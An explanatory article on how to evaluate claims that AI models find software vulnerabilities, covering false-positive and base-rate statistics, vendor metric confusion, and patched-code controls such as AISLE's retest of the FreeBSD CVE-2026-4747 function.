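# Patched-Code Controls and Base Rates in Evaluating AI Vulnerability Discovery

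## What it means to say that an AI found a vulnerability

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of language models to search software for flaws that an attacker could exploit. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it chose not to release to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Within two days the security company AISLE published a reply, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, in which its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, reported that small, cheap models recovered much of the same analysis when given the relevant code. Both companies have a commercial interest in what they published, since Anthropic charges for access to Mythos Preview and AISLE operates its own bug-finding system.

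Anthropic and AISLE both described models finding vulnerabilities, but the tasks differed considerably. Anthropic's model searched whole programs, while AISLE's models examined pieces of code already known to contain a flaw. Even a large number of finds doesn't show how often the same model flags code with nothing wrong in it. Explaining which numbers would let a reader judge such a claim requires a few terms from software and statistics.

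### A flaw and its repair

Programmers write software as text. A function is a named block of instructions that does one job, such as checking a password. Files contain functions, and a program's files together make up its codebase, which can be long. The codebase of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over networks, has 176,000 lines and 12% more words than *War and Peace*, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's lead developer.

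The following function is an invented example in the language C. It stores a name that arrives over the network.

```c
void save_name(const char *input, size_t length) {
    char name[64];
    memcpy(name, input, length);
    /* ... */
}
```

The line `char name[64]` sets aside 64 bytes of memory, a fixed-size space that programmers call a buffer. The `memcpy` line copies the incoming name into the buffer, however long the name is. If a sender supplies 100 bytes, the first 64 fill the buffer and the other 36 overwrite whatever lies next to it in memory. That may include the address from which the program will continue when the function ends, so a sender who chooses the extra bytes with care can take control of the program. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, gives this mistake the name "classic buffer overflow". One line before the copy repairs it:

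```c
    if (length > sizeof(name)) return;
```

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the software should prevent. The overflow in `save_name` is one. A misspelt menu item is a bug but not a vulnerability, because an attacker gains nothing from it. A patch is a change that removes a flaw, and maintainers are the people who look after the code and accept patches into it. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, with its own number. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the number is meant to let different parties be confident that they are discussing the same flaw.

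The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, one of the bodies that assign CVE numbers, requires that a flaw exist in publicly released software, so a mistake that developers catch before release never enters the CVE catalogue. The foundation also quotes the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, which depends on whether exploiting the weakness would harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and competent people can disagree about whether it would.

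A real flaw of the same type sat in the operating system FreeBSD for 17 years. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model. One FreeBSD function copied part of a network message into a 128-byte buffer whose first 32 bytes were already in use, which left room for 96. The only length check allowed up to 400 bytes, so an attacker could write 304 bytes past the end. The FreeBSD developer markj (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, fixed the flaw by adding a check that the copy would fit. The security advisory that FreeBSD (2026) issued on March 26 listed the number CVE-2026-4747, the affected versions (all supported ones), the patches, and a credit to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". The credit does not specify what Carlini and Claude each did, but Carlini and colleagues say that no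 human took part after the initial request to find a bug.

### Four different claims

"An AI found this vulnerability" can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The most modest meaning is that the AI recognised a known flaw in code that somebody had already singled out. Suppose an evaluator cuts `save_name` out of its program and asks a model whether this snippet is secure. The model passes if it points to the missing length check. AISLE's experiments were of this type. Fort isolated the relevant code from Anthropic's showcase examples and often added hints, such as advice to consider what happens when a number grows too large and wraps around. Fort discloses this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would manage in a fully autonomous scan.

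Fort also argues, with some justification, that the set-up is less artificial than it looks, because a well-designed search system would narrow a codebase down to snippets like these. But the same system would also return many safe snippets, and the model's answers on those matter just as much. Evidence that a model recognizes vulnerabilities therefore has to include its answers on both safe and vulnerable snippets, with the same prompt wording, because otherwise a model could pass by answering "vulnerable" every time.

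Saying that an AI found a flaw in a whole codebase without hints is a larger claim, because nobody narrowed the search in advance. In the procedure that Carlini and colleagues describe, the model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then take one file each, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy gets a prompt that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability, and it can run the program to check whether a suspected bug is real. A last copy reads the resulting bug reports and filters out the unimportant ones. File choice, prompts, repeated runs and checks together form a pipeline, and a success should be credited to the pipeline as much as to the model.

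To support this claim, an evaluator needs to give the AI the complete codebase with no pointer to the flaw, and record every run, including those that found nothing or raised a false alarm. The cost figures for OpenBSD, another operating system, show why the full record matters. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on it for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only with hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

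The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a find. *Antaeus* (2026) presents a tool that looks for logic flaws, where code runs without visible errors but does something its designers meant to forbid. The evaluation used 35 vulnerability cases, each in its full codebase, and the tool was not told which vulnerability, if any, was there. It earned credit only when its finding explained the flaw, because a tool can flag the right function for the wrong reason. A model that flagged `save_name` because the name is not encrypted would have picked the right function but missed the overflow.

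Tests of recognition and of search can both use flaws that are already public, but the model may then be relying on memory, having read about the flaw or seen the patch during training. Carlini and colleagues therefore turned to zero-days, which are flaws that the software's developers did not previously know about, because a model cannot have memorised a report that nobody had written. The evidence that a model found a zero-day consists largely of dates and outside confirmation. The maintainers have to agree that the flaw is real and that they had not heard of it before, and ideally a patch follows.

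A previously unknown flaw may still be of a familiar kind, however. As of May 2026, curl's lead developer had seen AI tools report only new instances of familiar kinds of vulnerability, and the FreeBSD overflow is also one of these. Testing an AI on unknown flaws is the best way to rule out memorised answers, but evaluators cannot count how many flaws it missed, as they can with a set of known flaws.

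The remaining claim is that the AI built a working attack, or exploit. The evidence is often a proof of concept, meaning an input that triggers the flaw, such as a 100-byte name that crashes the program containing `save_name`. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this shows only that the bug is reproducible or reachable. To show that an attacker could do harm with it, someone has to run the attack against the software with its usual defences switched on and obtain something of value, such as control of the machine.

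Reading the code is an unreliable way to judge whether a flaw can be exploited. In the FreeBSD case, Carlini and colleagues say they might at first have expected a standard compiler protection to stop any attack. It became clear only when the attack was tried that the protection did not cover this particular buffer. In the Linux kernel, by contrast, Mythos Preview found a number of flaws that allowed out-of-bounds memory writes. Many of them could be triggered remotely, but it could not exploit any of these because of the kernel's layered defences. It did succeed with attacks that start from an ordinary user account on the machine.

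A working exploit also does not prove that the model found the vulnerability. ExploitBench, a benchmark that Cheng and colleagues used, gives the model a vulnerable version of V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and the patch for the flaw. Mythos Preview managed to run code of its own choosing in 21 of 41 cases. That is strong evidence that it can exploit flaws, but it did not have to find them.

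### Counting right and wrong answers

These claims all describe successes. Judging a tool also requires knowing its failures, and the usual way to show both is a two-by-two table, with the real state of the code in the columns and the AI's verdict in the rows. The table below uses invented counts for an evaluation in which an AI is given 200 functions, half vulnerable and half safe.

| | Really vulnerable | Really safe | Total |
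|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises an alarm | 90 (true positives) | 30 (false positives) | 120 |
| AI raises no alarm | 10 (false negatives) | 70 (true negatives) | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real vulnerabilities that the AI flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of safe code that the AI leaves unflagged. If it leaves 70 out of 100 safe samples unflagged, its specificity is 70%. The false positive rate is the share of safe code that it flags, which is 30% in this example and always equals one minus specificity.

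Someone who has to deal with the alarms will care more about precision and the false discovery rate. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are real vulnerabilities, and the false discovery rate is the share that are wrong. The AI raised 120 alarms, of which 90 were right and 30 were wrong, so its precision was 75% and its false discovery rate was 25%.

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both count the same 30 mistakes. The false positive rate divides them by the number of safe functions, and the false discovery rate divides them by the number of alarms. The two rates are close in this example (30% and 25%) only because the evaluator chose equal numbers of safe and vulnerable functions. Published names can add to the confusion. Statisticians normally use "true positive rate" to mean sensitivity, but the 94.2%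 that Anthropic (2026) reports under that name on its disclosure dashboard is a positive predictive value among findings that outside firms had reviewed.

Suppose a tool raises an alarm on all 200 functions without reading them. It catches all 100 vulnerable ones, so its sensitivity is 100%. But its specificity is zero, and its alarms carry no information because it flags every function it is given. Fort makes the same point about tools that flag everything, and after publication AISLE reran its FreeBSD test on the patched function to see whether the models would stop raising alarms. A tool that never raises an alarm has 100% specificity but finds nothing, so neither figure means much without the other.

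A list of successes, however long, shows only the true positives. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) criticized Anthropic's announcement on these grounds, likening it to a "highlight reel" because the public did not know how many times the model had mistakenly flagged code as vulnerable. Anthropic had published one reassuring figure, that its expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. But that figure measures how well the model graded the reports, so it can't be used as the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output.

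False negatives and true negatives are harder to count in a real codebase than in a prepared test. False negatives are flaws that the AI missed, and nobody can count them until someone else finds them. The number of true negatives depends on the unit, because when the AI reports nothing, that could count as a correct verdict on one codebase, on several hundred files or on many thousands of lines. An evaluator who reports specificity therefore has to state the unit.

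curl offers a small real example. Its maintainers received a Mythos report on May 6, 2026, listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In the terms of the table that word belonged to the rows, because it recorded the AI's own verdict. The curl security team supplied the columns after some hours of work: one real vulnerability of low severity, three false positives and one ordinary bug. That makes a positive predictive value of one in five, from a sample far too small to generalise from. It also depends on what one counts. The report described about twenty bugs in all, and the lead developer found barely any false positives among them, so as a bug-finder the tool did much better than as a finder of vulnerabilities.

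The AI tool's sensitivity on curl, meaning the share of real vulnerabilities it detects, is unknown. Security researchers reported more suspected problems to the project while the developer was still drafting the account. New vulnerabilities were also unusually hard to find in curl, because earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months.

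## How the rarity of vulnerabilities makes most alarms false

In the invented evaluation above, the evaluator chose equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions. Most code in real programs is safe. A detector that does well on a balanced test can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a whole program, even if its accuracy on each kind of function stays the same.

### From benchmark to codebase

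Suppose a program has 50,000 functions, 50 of which contain a vulnerability. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of examined units that are vulnerable, here 0.1%. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 45 of the 50 vulnerable functions. It also flags 5% of the 49,950 safe ones, or about 2,500.

| | Really vulnerable | Really safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 2,498 | 2,543 |
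| No alarm | 5 | 47,452 | 47,457 |
| Total | 50 | 49,950 | 50,000 |

Only 45 of the 2,543 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of 1.8%. On a benchmark of 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions, the same detector would raise 90 true alarms and 5 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 95%. The detector flags 5% of safe functions in both cases, but the program has 999 safe functions for every vulnerable one, while the benchmark has equal numbers of each.

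Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence comes in, turns this into a formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all functions that are both vulnerable and flagged. The denominator is the share that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly. With the numbers above, the fraction is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.04995), or 0.0177.

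The same calculation is easier to do in odds. Before the scan, the odds that a randomly chosen function is vulnerable are 50 to 49,950, or 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Here it is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so the odds after an alarm are 18 to 999, or about 1 to 55. A flagged function is almost 18 times as likely to be vulnerable as an average one, but the alarm is still very probably false.

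For half of the alarms to be right, the false ones would have to drop from about 2,500 to 45. This requires a false positive rate of 0.09%, or a specificity of 99.91%. Better sensitivity hardly helps, since catching all 50 vulnerabilities at the original specificity would raise the predictive value only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

Somebody has to read about 57 reports for each real vulnerability. In *Xint's False Positive Rate*, Leano (2026) says a researcher needs 15 to 20 minutes to test one report. Leano's company, Xint, sells an AI bug-finder and has an interest in a low figure. Even at that rate, the 2,543 reports would take one person four to five months of full-time work.

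The predictive value also falls as developers fix vulnerabilities. Suppose they fix the 45 vulnerabilities and then buy another detector with the same error rates. Only five vulnerable functions remain, but there are about as many safe ones as before, so about one alarm in 560 will be right. A record of the alarms already dismissed would save some work if the new detector raises the same false alarms as the old one.

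### An argument from intrusion detection

Security researchers first encountered this problem in intrusion detection, the monitoring of a running system for signs of attack. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduces it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore how rare the disease is and conclude that the chance is 99%.

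Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that records a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten entries, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000 entries. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are right, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a system more than missed attacks do.

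Twenty-three years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reported that most detectors still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) found the base-rate fallacy in 10% of 30 papers from leading security conferences, including some on vulnerability discovery. When they surveyed the papers' authors, 77% of respondents agreed that the fallacy was frequent in the field.

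Brendan Dolan-Gavitt applied the argument to AI bug-finding at the Black Hat security conference in 2025. The slides, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, repeat Axelsson's medical quiz with the same numbers, followed by "Vulnerabilities are rare!" Dolan-Gavitt works for XBOW, which builds AI agents for attacking software, and presented the company's automatic validation of findings as the solution.

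The base-rate arithmetic from intrusion detection also holds for code, but the comparison has two limits. Intrusion alarms need a quick response, whereas a reviewer can examine code again later. Axelsson also assumed the base rate instead of measuring it. Axelsson called such probabilities subjective and asked for measurements, which are just as necessary for code.

### How common vulnerable code is

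Any base rate depends on the unit being counted. Suppose the program in the example has a million lines in 2,000 files, and each of its 50 vulnerabilities is a single faulty line.

| Unit | Number in the program | Number with a vulnerability | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.005% |
| Function | 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% |
| File | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| Whole program | 1 | 1 | 100% |

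Error rates also change with the unit, so the detector's 95% specificity for functions can't be combined with the 2% base rate for files. A file in this program has 25 functions on average. If false alarms occurred independently across functions, about 72% of the safe files would contain at least one. Some vulnerabilities also arise from how several functions interact, so no single function is vulnerable on its own.

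The rarity of vulnerabilities depends heavily on the programming language. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google's historical data for C and C++ show about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities, such as buffer overflows, per million lines of code. For Rust, a language designed to prevent such mistakes, it estimates 0.2 per million lines.

If the example program had the C and C++ density, with each flaw in a different function, 2% of its functions would be vulnerable and 27% of the detector's alarms would be correct. With the Rust density, about one alarm in 14,000 would be correct. The Rust figure is very uncertain because it comes from five million lines of code with a single flaw, which developers caught before release. The C and C++ figure is historical, so it may include flaws that did not all exist at the same time.

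The base rate also depends on what counts as a vulnerability. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, points out that this depends on a security policy, which differs between organisations. For example, some name servers, the machines that translate web addresses into numbers, are meant to accept queries from anyone on the internet, but the same behaviour is a vulnerability on a server meant only for a local network.

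In November 2026, the curl project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by the project's lead developer, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four. The positive predictive value was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for bugs of any kind. The maintainers had also recently begun to dismiss far-fetched problems that they would once have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities. A stricter policy like this lowers the base rate even if the code stays the same.

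### Estimating what nobody has found

The number of known vulnerabilities is only a minimum, and it depends on how hard people have looked. In May 2026 the Mythos scan added one confirmed vulnerability to curl's list. By November the project had confirmed 81 for the year in about 185,000 lines of code, according to Stenberg, the lead developer. That is about one per 2,300 lines. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the release planned for October 14 alone would fix 22. Unless the developers introduced all 22 over the summer, some were in the code when Mythos scanned it.

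Only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities were of a kind that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. That is about 76 per million lines, far below Google's 1,000, though the curl figure includes only vulnerabilities found in one year. A density measured in one codebase can therefore be wrong for another by a factor of ten or more, even if the two are written in similar languages.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes two ways to estimate how many flaws remain, one of which is for developers to plant some vulnerabilities and see what share their testers find. If the testers find 60% of the planted vulnerabilities, they may have found about 60% of the natural ones too, provided both kinds are equally hard to spot.

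The other method compares two independent searches. Say a review team finds 30 vulnerabilities and leaves them unfixed. A testing team then finds 20, including 12 of the reviewers' 30, or 40%. If the testers also found 40% of all the vulnerabilities, the total is 50. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites a tool, VSAT, that applies it to security audits by language models.

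The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws. Two language models trained on similar material probably miss the same flaws, so their agreement is weak evidence that few flaws remain to be found.

Experts could more directly measure how common vulnerabilities are by thoroughly examining a random sample of functions. But if one function in a thousand is vulnerable, more than a third of random samples of 1,000 will contain no vulnerable functions. A precise estimate would require examining tens of thousands of functions carefully.

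Spring doubts that anyone could ever complete the count. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, says that no general procedure can decide every interesting question about what programs do, and Spring concludes from it that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited. This is compatible with Dolan-Gavitt's premise that vulnerabilities are rare, because a program has a finite number of functions and a single function can contain many flaws. The predictive value of an alarm depends on the share of functions that are vulnerable, which can be roughly estimated despite Rice's theorem.

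Evaluators without a measured base rate may be tempted to take one from a research dataset. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents PrimeVul, a dataset drawn from 755 projects. It has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 benign ones, so 3% of its functions are vulnerable. At that base rate, 35% of the example detector's alarms would be right, about twenty times the share in the 50,000-function program.

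That 3% reflects how Ding and colleagues collected functions from recorded changes that had fixed a vulnerability. The vulnerable examples are functions as they were before the fix, and the benign examples are the repaired versions and other functions that the fix did not change. Changes that fixed no vulnerability contributed no functions, which raises the share of vulnerable ones. If some of the "benign" functions contain undiscovered flaws, the true share is higher still. PrimeVul is more realistic than a half-and-half test, but its 3% can't serve as an estimate for a codebase that nobody has searched yet.

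### Which scores survive a change of base rate

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure when vulnerabilities are rare. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives the example of 100 pieces of code, one of them vulnerable, where a model that calls everything safe is 99% accurate but misses the vulnerability.

PrimeVul's test set has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 benign functions, so a program that never raised an alarm would be 97.3% accurate. None of the five openly available models that Ding and colleagues trained to detect vulnerable functions was more accurate than that.

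Many researchers instead report F1, which combines precision and recall in a single number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). F1 depends on the base rate because precision does. The example detector has an F1 of 0.92 on the balanced benchmark and 0.03 on the program.

Arp and colleagues recommend precision and recall for rare events but warn that both can mislead when the test contains too many of the rare cases. Readers can easily correct precision if the evaluator has published the test's base rate. They convert precision to odds, divide by the odds of a vulnerability in the test, and multiply by the odds in the code of interest. The detector's 94.7% precision on the balanced benchmark converts to odds of about 18 to 1. The odds of a vulnerability are 1 to 1 in the benchmark and 1 to 999 in the program, so the corrected odds are about 18 to 999, which is a precision of 1.8%.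 F1 alone isn't enough for this correction, because different pairs of precision and recall can give the same F1.

The correction assumes that the two error rates stay the same, so those rates are the figures to publish. *The state of AI for security*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, reports both for a benchmark in which roughly half the samples are vulnerable and half are safe. AWS tested 12 models with two prompts, a direct one that asked for a verdict and another that asked for proof that an attack would work. Some of the results appear below, with the precision they imply at two base rates.

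| Model and prompt | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | Precision if 50% is vulnerable | Precision if 0.1% is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, direct | 99.0% | 100.0% | 1.0 | 50% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct | 41.5% | 94.8% | 2.3 | 70% | 0.23% |
| Claude Opus 5, proof of exploit | 24.9% | 83.2% | 3.3 | 77% | 0.33% |
| GPT-5.4, proof of exploit | 10.1% | 66.4% | 6.6 | 87% | 0.65% |

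Mistral Large caught every vulnerability by flagging nearly everything, so an alarm from it barely changed the odds that the code was vulnerable. Claude Opus 5 with the proof-of-exploit prompt had the highest accuracy, 79.3%. GPT-5.4 missed a third of the vulnerabilities, but its alarms would be right about twice as often as Claude's in code where vulnerabilities are rare.

The figures are useful for judging how well a model can sort code that already looks suspicious, but the last column is not a forecast for ordinary software. AWS designed its safe samples to look dangerous and discarded those the models easily judged correctly. Most functions in a real program look less dangerous and should cause fewer false alarms. The twelve models also had to answer in one pass without tools, and they did not include GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model that AWS mentions.

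AWS considers false positive and false negative rates below 10% the minimum for production use. It is hard to tell how demanding this is without a base rate. In the 50,000-function program, a detector exactly at the limit has a likelihood ratio of 9 and would raise 111 false alarms for each correct one. Ding and colleagues set a much stricter limit, allowing a false positive rate of at most 0.5%, and then measure how many vulnerabilities the model misses. In the example program, that limit still permits 250 false alarms. Even if the model also raised 45 correct alarms, only 15% of its alarms would be correct.

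*RealVuln* (2026) argues instead that a miss should count for more than a false alarm, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. On this view, a tool with 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate protects more code than one with 25% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

In the example program, the high-recall tool would find 45 vulnerabilities among roughly 15,000 alarms, and the cautious tool would find 12 or 13 among 2,500. *RealVuln* is right to favor recall if the team can check every alarm. If the team has time for only 1,000 randomly chosen alarms, it would find about three vulnerabilities with the high-recall tool and five with the cautious one. A good ranking of the alarms could reverse that result. High recall helps only if someone checks the alarms, so the weight it deserves depends on how many the team can check.

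### The same name for different rates

*VulDeePecker* (2018), which presents an early vulnerability detector based on deep learning, uses "false positive rate" in its standard sense, the share of safe code that the detector flags as vulnerable. Companies often use the term for the false discovery rate, which is the share of alarms that are false.

Most of the alarms in Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) were false. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, so it has a commercial interest in how AI agents compare with them. It ran two agents on 11 open-source web applications with more than 800,000 lines of Python, and its researchers checked all 445 findings by hand. Of the 330 findings from Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, 46 were real, as were 21 of the 115 from Codex, running o4-mini.

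Semgrep calls these results true positive rates of 14% and 18%, and false positive rates of 86% and 82%. In their standard sense, these terms would mean that Claude Code missed 86% of the vulnerabilities and flagged 86% of the safe code. Its likelihood ratio would be 0.16, so an alarm would be evidence that the code was safe.

The 14% and 18% are in fact positive predictive values. The applications had about 7,000 Python files, so even if each of Claude Code's 284 wrong reports concerned a different file, it raised false alarms on only about 4% of the files. Claude Code's sensitivity is unknown because Semgrep acknowledges that it couldn't measure false negatives in real applications.

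Semgrep's results also show that the same tool's precision can vary greatly between applications. Claude Code looked for places where a user could reach another person's data by changing an identifier in a request. All ten of its reports were right in one application, and all seven were wrong in another. A difference in base rates may explain this, though the second application's code may also have been harder to judge. The prompt may also have encouraged false reports, because it told the agents that somebody had already reported several vulnerabilities of this type.

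Xint's claimed false positive rate of under 25% is also a share of reports, and it covers only the most serious ones. Leano explains that researchers try to trigger each of the highest-ranked findings. On OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, Xint flagged 411 possible vulnerabilities and rated 17 as critical. The researchers could trigger 14 of the 17, so Leano gives a rate of 18%. For Ghostscript, which processes documents, 4 of 21 were wrong, and for the database Postgres, 6 of 27 were wrong.

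Leano acknowledges that false positives may be more or less common among the less severe findings. Because of the 394 other OpenSSL candidates, the overall positive predictive value could be anywhere between 3% and 99%. The 18% may still be useful to a team that plans to read only the critical reports. It doesn't show how often Xint flags safe code, because calculating that would require knowing how much safe code Xint examined.

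The ambiguity can also affect advice about what users will accept. *RealVuln* reports that developers stop trusting tools once false positive rates exceed roughly 30%. Developers see a tool's reports but not the safe code it passed over, so the threshold presumably refers to the share of reports that are wrong. Under the standard definition, a 30% false positive rate would mean about 15,000 false alarms in the example program, and developers would stop trusting the tool long before that. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) avoids the problem by using the term "false discovery rate" for the share of warnings in real projects that are wrong.

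## Testing the same code before and after the fix

Measuring a false positive rate requires safe code to test on. One source is a patched twin, which is the vulnerable code after the fix. A patched-code control gives the AI both versions to check whether it still reports the vulnerability in the patched one.

The vulnerable and patched versions of `save_name` have the same buffer and the same `memcpy`, and differ only in the line that checks the length. If a model calls both versions vulnerable, its answer is not evidence that the check is missing, because it gives the same answer when the check is there. The model may have reacted to the `memcpy`, the network input, or a prompt to look for vulnerabilities. An unrelated safe function is a weaker control. If a model flags the unpatched `save_name` but not a function that adds two numbers, either the missing check or the `memcpy` could explain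 the difference.

*Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes an error of this kind. A patched function rejected any size above a maximum, but the detection system still flagged the arithmetic that the new check protected. The system caught all 132 vulnerable samples in its test. For integer overflows, where a number grows too large for its storage and wraps around, it also flagged 90% of the safe samples.

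### Four outcomes for a pair

The model gives one verdict on the vulnerable version of the code and one on the patched version, and Ding and colleagues sorted these pairs of verdicts into four outcomes. The model can be right about both versions, flag both, pass both, or get both wrong by passing the vulnerable version and flagging the patched one. The table shows the expected results of four ways of answering that ignore the code.

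| Way of answering | Both right | Both flagged | Both passed | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flag | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Never flag | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Flag 80% at random | 16% | 64% | 4% | 16% | 0.62 |

If a model flags each version at random with probability p, it flags both versions in p² of the pairs and passes both in (1 − p)². It gets both right in p(1 − p) of the pairs and both wrong in another p(1 − p). *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) uses this as the baseline for judging real models.

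Flagging everything gets the highest F1 score in the table. Measuring the share of pairs with both verdicts right corrects that, but a coin flip still scores 25%, higher than 65 of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested. A coin flip is useless as a detector because it reverses as many pairs as it gets right. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed share from the correct share to get a net score, which is zero for every row of the table.

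The net score is the share of pairs a model gets right minus the share it reverses by flagging only the patched version. It also equals sensitivity minus the false positive rate. Sensitivity includes the pairs where the model gets both versions right or flags both, and the false positive rate includes the pairs where it flags both or reverses them, so the pairs where it flags both cancel out. In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B got 20.7% of the pairs right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 17.7%. But Qwen reversed 11.2% and Claude reversed 1.9%, so Claude had the higher net score, 15.8 points to 9.5.

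### AISLE's test of a FreeBSD function

AISLE's first test of the FreeBSD flaw, CVE-2026-4747, did not include a patched version of the code. Fort isolated the vulnerable function and gave it to eight models, each with one request and no tools. In the prompt, Fort told the models that the function handles credentials from the network and that their length comes from the incoming packet. All eight reported the overflow, including GPT-OSS-20b, an open model that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

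To check a message's signature, the function fills the start of its 128-byte buffer with eight header fields of four bytes each and then copies in the sender's credential. The fix by markj puts a check before the copy. Without its logging and bookkeeping, it reads:

```c
if (oa->oa_length > sizeof(rpchdr) - 8 * BYTES_PER_XDR_UNIT)
    return (FALSE);
```

`oa_length` is the length of the credential and `rpchdr` is the buffer. The function now rejects any credential longer than 128 − 8 × 4 = 96 bytes. The rest of the function is unchanged.

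After AISLE published its results, Chase Brower reported on X that GPT-OSS-20b still found a vulnerability in the patched version. Fort called this "a very fair test" and on April 9 added results from rerunning seven models on both the unpatched and patched code. Most models had three runs on each version. Gemma 4 31B had fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of the original eight, was not rerun.

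| Model | Alarms on vulnerable version | Alarms on patched version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 20 of 20 | 13 of 19 |

The models were right in all 20 runs on the vulnerable version and in 6 of 19 on the patched one. Their most common argument against the patched version was that the length might be negative, but FreeBSD declares `oa_length` as an unsigned integer, which cannot hold a negative value. If the length were signed, −1 would pass the check because it is not greater than 96, and `memcpy` would then treat it as an enormous positive number, a flaw that some C programs do have.

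Fort gives a second reason why the objection fails. In C, `sizeof` produces an unsigned number, and when a program compares a signed number with it, C first converts the signed number to unsigned. A length of −1 would become a huge positive number, and the check would reject it.

`oa_length` is declared in another file, so a model that saw only the function had to guess its type. The official fix may make the wrong guess more likely, because its log message prints the length with `%d`, C's format for signed integers. But the conversion rule applies whatever the type, so a model that knew the rule could have dismissed the objection without seeing the declaration.

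Pooled over all runs, sensitivity was 100% and the false positive rate was 68%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. If a reviewer has one of the two versions and considers both equally likely, an alarm raises the probability that it is the vulnerable one from 50% to 59%. A "safe" verdict would be far more informative, because no run on the vulnerable version produced one.

The pooled ratio hides large differences between models. The ratio is 1 for GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, so their alarms did not help distinguish the vulnerable version from the patched one. Qwen3 32B has a ratio of 3. GPT-OSS-120b raised no false alarms, so its ratio has no finite estimate.

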